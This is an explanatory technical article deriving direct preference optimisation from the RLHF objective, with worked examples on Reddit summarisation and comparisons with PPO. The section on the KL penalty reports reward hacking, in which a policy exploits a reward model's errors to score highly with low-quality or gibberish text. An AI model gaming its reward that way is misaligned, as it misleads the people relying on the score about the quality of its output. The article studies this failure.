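# Direct preference optimisation in place of a separate reward model: one-step tasks and longer horizons

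## What does a separate reward model do in preference-based fine-tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using people's choices between its outputs. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and produces text by drawing one token after another. Training on a large body of text makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering well. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer.

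In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between responses, train a second network (the reward model) on those choices to give text a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the same objective but merges the last two stages into one.

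The pipeline for language models goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summarising Reddit posts, the running example here. In one post, a young man is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day. He will cycle to the beach with someone he met at a festival, and he wants advice. Suppose a model produces two summaries. One mentions the beach and asks what to bring. The other adds that this is a first date, that the pair are cycling there, and that the writer is nervous. A person reads both and picks the second.

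In the usual notation, the post is the prompt, $x$, and a summary is a response, $y$. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole summary given the post, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The two summaries and the label make a preference pair, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser.

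### From choices to scores

A preference label carries very little information: this summary rather than that one. Getting a score out of many such labels takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

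$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the fuller summary of the beach post has a reward of 3 and the thinner one a reward of 1, the gap is 2 and the preference probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

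The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 103 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 3 and 1. Because the two responses in a pair share a prompt, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt changes no predictions. Stiennon and colleagues used some of this freedom to shift their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The same freedom means that comparisons within prompts cannot, by themselves, show whether a good summary of one post deserves a higher score than a good summary of another.

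A model of noisy choice suits the data. When the researchers on the Reddit project judged the same pairs, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Two independent judges who each followed the 0.88 probability above would agree about 79% of the time. But Bradley-Terry is still an assumption about people. It gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

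### The three stages

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good responses by raising the probability of each of their tokens. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. Without this stage, a model might continue the young man's post instead of summarising it, leaving few summaries worth comparing. The later stages start from the fine-tuned model's weights.

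However, the supervised objective used for imitation treats inventing a fact the same as picking a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every example in the data, including the poor ones.

The second stage fits the reward model. The developers copy the supervised model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. They then adjust the network, $r_\phi$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which amounts to minimising a logistic loss averaged over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs:

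$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the reward model scores the fuller beach summary 2 points above the other. The loss on the pair is 0.13 if the person picked the fuller summary and 2.13 if they picked the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has a size of 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so training concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

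The Reddit dataset holds 64,832 human comparisons between existing summaries. Further training produces new summaries at every update, too many for people to compare by hand, so this stage uses the existing comparisons to train a reward model that can score a new summary on its own. The third stage, reinforcement learning, therefore needs new prompts but no new human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, possibly with some overlap.

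In the third stage the policy generates responses of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is over prompts from the dataset, and the first term is the average score. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the supervised model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

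The Reddit results indicate what the second and third stages added to the first. Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. Some of the improvement came from the new policies writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between supervised training and training with feedback.

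### What the KL penalty prevents

To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the log of a ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree. If a summary has become eight times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the log of that ratio is 2.08, so with $\beta = 1$ the penalty on that summary slightly exceeds the 2-point reward gap of the earlier example. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is only 0.21. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to raise its score.

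The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model is an estimate that is good only for text resembling its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising the learned score alone may lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the end point as low-quality or even gibberish text that the reward model scores highly, a case of reward hacking. Even in less extreme cases, Lambert points out, answers cut off by a length limit can get unpredictable scores because they differ from the finished answers in the reward model's training data. The penalty limits how far the policy can move into regions where the score means little, but it does not correct the reward model, so the policy can still exploit errors close to the reference policy.

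The KL penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy for a fixed reward model would put all its probability on whichever summary scored highest. The KL divergence contains the negative of the policy's entropy (the spread of its probabilities), so subtracting the divergence from the reward adds a bonus for spread. In some of the 2019 experiments, people judged only the style of a continuation, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

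### The networks that PPO needs

The third stage uses reinforcement learning instead of ordinary gradient descent on the score, because a response consists of discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling of a token. Early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, checks which turned out better than expected, and makes their tokens more probable.

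PPO in this form needs four networks. The policy, which is being trained, generates the responses. The reward model, now frozen, scores them. The reference policy, also frozen, supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The value network, trained alongside the policy, predicts from a partly written response how much reward is still to come. The difference between that prediction and the reward that follows is the advantage, and its sign determines whether a token becomes more or less likely. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and value network the same size. At 6.7 billion parameters each, these three and the reference policy total about 27 billion.

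Only the policy has to generate text, while the other three process existing text. The policy must generate new text throughout training because each update depends on the current version's output, and Rafailov and colleagues say this sampling adds significantly to RLHF's computation. PPO also limits each update by comparing the policy with the slightly older version that generated the current batch. That older version is not the reference policy, and PPO needs only its stored token probabilities for the comparison.

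In the usual implementation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward model's score is applied once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is applied at each token. The per-token penalties sum to the penalty for the whole response because the log of a product of token probabilities is the sum of their logs.

### Episodes, transitions and trajectories

Reinforcement learning grew up around tasks that unfold over time, such as balancing a pole or playing a game, and its vocabulary reflects that. At each step an agent finds itself in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which the policy draws with probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The change to the next state, $s_{t+1}$, is the transition. It is deterministic if the action fixes the next state and stochastic if chance enters. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, and its trajectory is the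 full sequence of states and actions, including whatever the environment sent back. Over $T$ steps a trajectory $\tau$ has the probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \underbrace{\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{policy}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Training changes the factors $\pi$. The factors $p$ belong to the environment, and in a deterministic one they all equal 1 along any trajectory that can occur.

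Summarising the beach post takes one step if the whole summary counts as a single action. The model receives a post and writes a summary, which is then judged, and the summary has no influence on which post comes next. This is a one-step episode, or contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context. Theoretical work often adopts this view. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) formulates RLHF as a contextual bandit problem with a KL penalty.

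Writing the same summary can also be described as a task with several dozen steps. At each step, the state is the post plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO this way, treating each token as a time step and giving no reward until the summary was complete.

By contrast, an agent asked to summarise the discussion around the post has to search the site, open pages and respond to the results. A page may fail to load, or a comment may have disappeared since the last attempt. Lambert lists tool calls, code execution and web browsing as actions of this kind, which are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

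| | One response judged as a whole | A response seen token by token | An agent in an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far | The task and everything done and received so far |
| Action | The entire response | The next token | A message, search, command or other move |
| Transition | None: the episode ends | Deterministic: the token joins the text | Often stochastic: the environment replies |
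| Steps per episode | One | One per token | One per move, often many |
| Usual judgement | On the response | On the finished response | On the outcome, sometimes on single steps |

The last setting also has preference pairs, but each pair is two trajectories from the same start instead of two summaries. Such comparisons predate RLHF for language models. In 2017 work that Lambert treats as the field's main starting point, people chose between stretches of agents playing Atari games.

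## How does DPO remove the separate reward model?

DPO treats a whole response as one action, so the objective of the third RLHF stage (reward minus a KL penalty) has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. They then substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry model and obtained a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

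### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose for now that the reward of every response to it is available. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms of the objective fit under one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, because $r/\beta$ is the log of $e^{r/\beta}$:

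$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference probability of a response times a factor that grows with its reward. If these products summed to 1 over all responses, they would form a probability distribution, the expectation would be a KL divergence, and the problem would be solved. In general they sum to some other number, the partition function:

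$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing each product by $Z(x)$ gives a distribution that does sum to 1,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and in terms of $\pi^*$ the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy but not on $\pi$, so the choice of policy affects only the divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Multiplying back by $-\beta$ gives the original objective's value at $\pi^*$, $\beta\log Z(x)$.

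Suppose the supervised model could write only three summaries of the beach post, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable summary has the lowest reward. The calculation below uses $\beta = 1$.

| Summary | Reference probability | Reward $r$ | Product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | Optimal probability $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
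|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | -1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | -0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Sum | 1 | | $Z = 2.793$ | 1 | |

C goes from least to most probable, but the optimal policy keeps nearly half its probability on the other two. Its average reward is 1.350, up from 0.7 under the reference policy. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.323 leaves 1.027, which is $\log Z$. Putting all the probability on C would give the full reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.609, for a net of 0.391, which is less than the 0.7 from leaving the reference policy unchanged.

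B loses a little probability despite its reward of 1, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is 1.027 here. The probabilities also depend heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, C receives more than 99.99% of the probability. At $\beta = 10$, A is still the most likely summary, with probabilities of 0.465 for A, 0.308 for B and 0.227 for C.

The formula is older than DPO. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the optimum $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward supplying the evidence.

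Even with the formula, $\pi^*$ is hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$ possible texts of 40 tokens. Sampling does not help much, because $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, and when $\beta$ is small, a few very rare responses with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at $\beta = 0.1$ takes about $10^{40}$ samples. PPO moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ in small steps without ever computing the sum.

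### Reading the reward off the policy

DPO also avoids computing $Z(x)$, but by algebra. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Someone who had the optimal policy but had lost the reward behind it could therefore recover the reward, except for a number that is the same for every response to the prompt. The recoverable part is the implicit reward, which any policy $\pi$ has:

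$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In the example, the optimal policy's implicit rewards for A, B and C are -1.027, -0.027 and 0.973 (the last column of the table). Each is the original reward minus $\log Z$, so C's reward is still 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than A's.

Bradley-Terry uses only such differences. Substituting the expression for the reward into it gives

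$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\Big] - \Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\Big]\right).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in each bracket and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

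The intractable sum cancels, so the probability of a human choice depends only on two policies. In the example, the probability that a person prefers C to A is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, whether calculated from the rewards or from the policies. Rafailov and colleagues show that the cancellation also works for rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses.

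### The loss

Nobody has $\pi^*$ at the start of training. But the last equation can give a probability for each recorded choice under any candidate policy, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

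This is the reward model's loss from the second stage of RLHF, averaged over the same preference pairs, with the implicit reward replacing the score $r_\phi$. Fitting the implicit reward produces the policy itself, rather than only a scorer as fitting $r_\phi$ does.

The loss on one pair depends on the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the fuller beach summary a log-probability of -60 and the thinner one -40. A longer text usually has a lower probability because its probability is a product of more factors. Partway through training, the policy gives them -58 and -41, so the log-ratios are 2 and -1. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the implicit rewards are 1 and -0.5. The gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. Before the first update, the policy and the reference policy were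 identical, so for every pair both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $\log 2$, or 0.69.

At this stage the thinner summary is still about 24 million times as probable as the fuller one, down from 485 million. The loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on which response the policy itself ranks higher. The formula for the optimum has the same feature:

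$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favours the loser strongly enough, the optimal policy still favours it, as with summary A at $\beta = 10$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are therefore equivalent only under a condition on the reference policy, but acknowledge that the RLHF optimum can also favour the loser.

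### What an update does

Write $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its slope with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is frozen, so its terms vanish from the gradient of $u$:

$$\nabla_\theta u = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

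Multiplying the two and averaging over the dataset gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each pair pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. A small enough step on one pair widens the gap between the two log-probabilities, although the winner's probability may still fall.

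The weight is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, of the choice the person did not make. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. In the beach example, it has dropped to 0.18 with the gap at 1.5. It would be 0.82 if the implicit rewards favoured the thinner summary by the same margin. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order, just as it did for the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that shrinks, nothing slows training as it lowers the log-probabilities of the rejected responses.

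When people disagree about a pair, the weights also determine where training stops. Suppose 100 people compare summaries A and C, and 88 choose C. Those 88 labels each push the gap up with weight $\sigma(-u)$, and the other 12 each push it down with weight $\sigma(u)$. These pushes balance when $\sigma(u) = 0.88$, at a gap of about 2, which is the true difference in reward.

When $\beta$ is small, the policy must move further from the reference policy to produce a reward gap of 2, because the difference between the two log-ratios has to reach $2/\beta$. This difference is 2 at $\beta = 1$ and 20 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore permits large departures from the reference policy in DPO, as it does in RLHF, even though the DPO loss has no separate KL term.

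### Why a log-ratio can stand in for any reward

A reward network can give any number to any response. Implicit rewards have less freedom, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 1.$$

The rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the example break this rule because they give a sum of 2.793, so no policy has exactly those implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can still learn all the preferences that a reward model can, by sorting rewards into equivalence classes.

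Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Because $f(x)$ is the same for every response, adding it multiplies each product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and the sum $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and their ratio, which is the optimal policy, does not change. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example raises $Z$ from 2.793 to about 414.6 and leaves the optimal probabilities at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

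Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ if $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The proof subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$. That term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward stays in the same class. The new reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ by the equation that expresses the reward through the policy.

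There is only one such reward in each class. If policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ had implicit rewards that differed by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y\mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1 over all responses, so $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0.

The theorem therefore shows that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Preference pairs leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. A separate reward model needs a convention to fix this constant, whereas DPO fixes it by making $Z(x)$ equal 1. The optimal policy for the learned reward is then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which is the network that DPO has trained.

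### The assumptions behind the equivalence

Theorem 1 concerns only which rewards a log-ratio can express. To conclude that DPO ends at the same policy as training a reward model and optimising against it, we must also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward, since the substitution that removed $Z(x)$ relied on that model. The standard reward model relies on it too.

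The reference policy must also give every response some probability, because if it gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so this condition holds in theory, but the comparisons must also cover the responses. If people in the example compared only A and C, any policy that made C 2.96 times as probable as A would minimise the loss, including one with 96% of its probability on B. Comparing B with either of the others would rule that policy out. In the standard DPO recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference policy, which at least concentrates the labels on text it is likely to write.

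The derivation also assumes that the policy is flexible enough to match $\pi^*$, which was picked from all possible distributions, one prompt at a time. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a policy tabular, meaning that the probability of every response to every prompt can be adjusted separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are such probabilities, so changing one response's probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO still recovers the RLHF policy if the network can express the true reward as an implicit reward. Otherwise, DPO finds the nearest reward that the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Two datasets with the same underlying preferences but different mixes of pairs can therefore lead to different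 policies.

The equivalence also assumes exact optimisation, meaning unlimited preference data and training that reaches the true minimum of each loss. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that under exact optimisation both methods reach the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective, as long as the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the optimal policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) instead assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and proves that exact optimisation then gives the same policy with or without the reward model. This theorem covers a version of the problem with no reference policy and an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty.

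### What DPO removes and what it keeps

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in use while the policy trains | Policy, reward model, value network, reference policy | Policy, reference policy |
| Text generated during training | New responses for every update | None |
| Prompts | Labelled pairs for the reward model, then unlabelled prompts | Labelled pairs only |
| Model of human choice | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry |
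| Closeness to the reference policy | A KL penalty taken off the reward | The log-ratio inside the loss |
| Strength of the penalty | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |

With 6.7 billion parameters per network, as in the Reddit experiments, DPO's two networks would total 13.4 billion parameters, half the total for PPO's four networks. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once and then unload it. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at about 50%.

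DPO needs no value network because it doesn't estimate advantages. Rafailov and colleagues connect the value network to the partition function $Z(x)$, since $\beta\log Z(x)$ serves as a baseline for the reward in the RL stage. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change the optimal policy, but leaving it in can make the gradient estimates very noisy. A value network can learn the baseline, or it can be estimated from a single sample by scoring responses relative to a human-written one. DPO's implicit reward already has the baseline subtracted.

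*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, that also do without a value network when they estimate advantages. These algorithms still generate responses during training and need a source of rewards.

DPO trains on responses that were sampled before training, rather than sampling new ones as it trains. Developers often reuse a public dataset of compared responses, and the model that wrote them may not be available to serve as the reference policy. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data. DPO also does not use the unlabelled prompts on which PPO trains.

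$\beta$ plays a slightly different role in DPO than in reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that a DPO run moves toward a solution determined by its dataset and its value of $\beta$, while reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on fresh samples and can adjust the penalty's strength during training. Some later variants, such as SimPO and ORPO, also drop the reference policy. They still contrast the winner with the loser, but their losses no longer follow from the KL-penalised objective.

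### Why the responses have to come in pairs

Much of the feedback that a deployed model receives concerns one response at a time, such as a user's thumbs-up. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that such data is cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons. But a single response with a reward gives a single equation,

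$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x),$$

and there is no second response to subtract, so $Z(x)$ stays.

Without the $\log Z$ term, setting C's log-ratio equal to its reward of 2 in the three-summary example would require a probability of $0.2\,e^2$, or 1.478, which is impossible. B has a reward of 1, just below $\log Z$, so its optimal probability is slightly lower than its reference probability even though its reward is positive. We can't tell this from the reward alone. Comparing B with C avoids the problem because it constrains only the difference between their log-ratios.

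Richemond and colleagues deal with the missing term by learning it. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a second function $V(x)$ alongside the policy and minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The optimal $V(x)$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the policy and $V$ together have a unique optimum if the data covers the same responses as the reference policy. DRO therefore brings back a value function. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the value function serves as a baseline, and omitting it only adds noise because the responses come from the current policy. DRO trains on responses from a fixed dataset, so omitting $V$ would push the policy towards the wrong optimum.

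Matrenok and colleagues instead choose a reward for which $Z(x)$ is easy to compute. They replace the reward of a response with its quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Provided the original rewards vary continuously, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so for every prompt

$$Z = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1),$$

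which is 1.718 at $\beta = 1$. Finding the quantiles means sampling reference responses to each prompt and scoring them all, so the method needs either a separate reward model or an automatic test, such as running a program to see how many test cases it passes.

*KTO* (2024) learns from single responses labelled good or bad by comparing each response's reward with a reference point. This can break reward equivalence, because adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged but alters the values KTO computes if the reference point stays fixed. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes one partition function for all prompts in a training batch.

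Using pairs to cancel $Z(x)$ also discards information, because a comparison does not record whether both responses were good or both were bad. Matrenok and colleagues point out that even when both responses are better than what the policy currently generates, DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected one.

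## How closely does DPO match a separate reward model on one-step tasks?

DPO is equivalent to RLHF under conditions that real training runs meet only approximately. In the first experiments, in 2023, DPO did better. In most later comparisons, reinforcement learning did better, by a few points on general benchmarks and by far more on programming problems. However, the starting model and the tuning of PPO can matter as much as the choice of method.

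### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, each with one prompt and one response. In the most controlled task, a model received the opening of an IMDb film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preferred response in every training pair. The team could therefore measure exactly how much reward each policy earned, which nobody can do with human preferences. All policies started from GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews.

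A policy can usually gain reward by moving further from the reference policy, so one score per method would be misleading. The team instead plotted reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs with different settings, including target divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence, beating both PPO trained with a learned reward model and PPO trained on the classifier's true scores. The second version of PPO used no learned reward model, so it must have fallen short of the best policy for the objective that both methods share.

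The summarisation test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work. GPT-4 compared each new summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

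A gap of four points is small for a GPT-4 judge, whose preferences can shift by more than that with the wording of the prompt. In a direct comparison between DPO at temperature 0.25 and PPO at temperature 0, people preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% when the prompt asked only which better summarised the important points, which would have reversed the ranking. The main results use the prompt that mentioned concision. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

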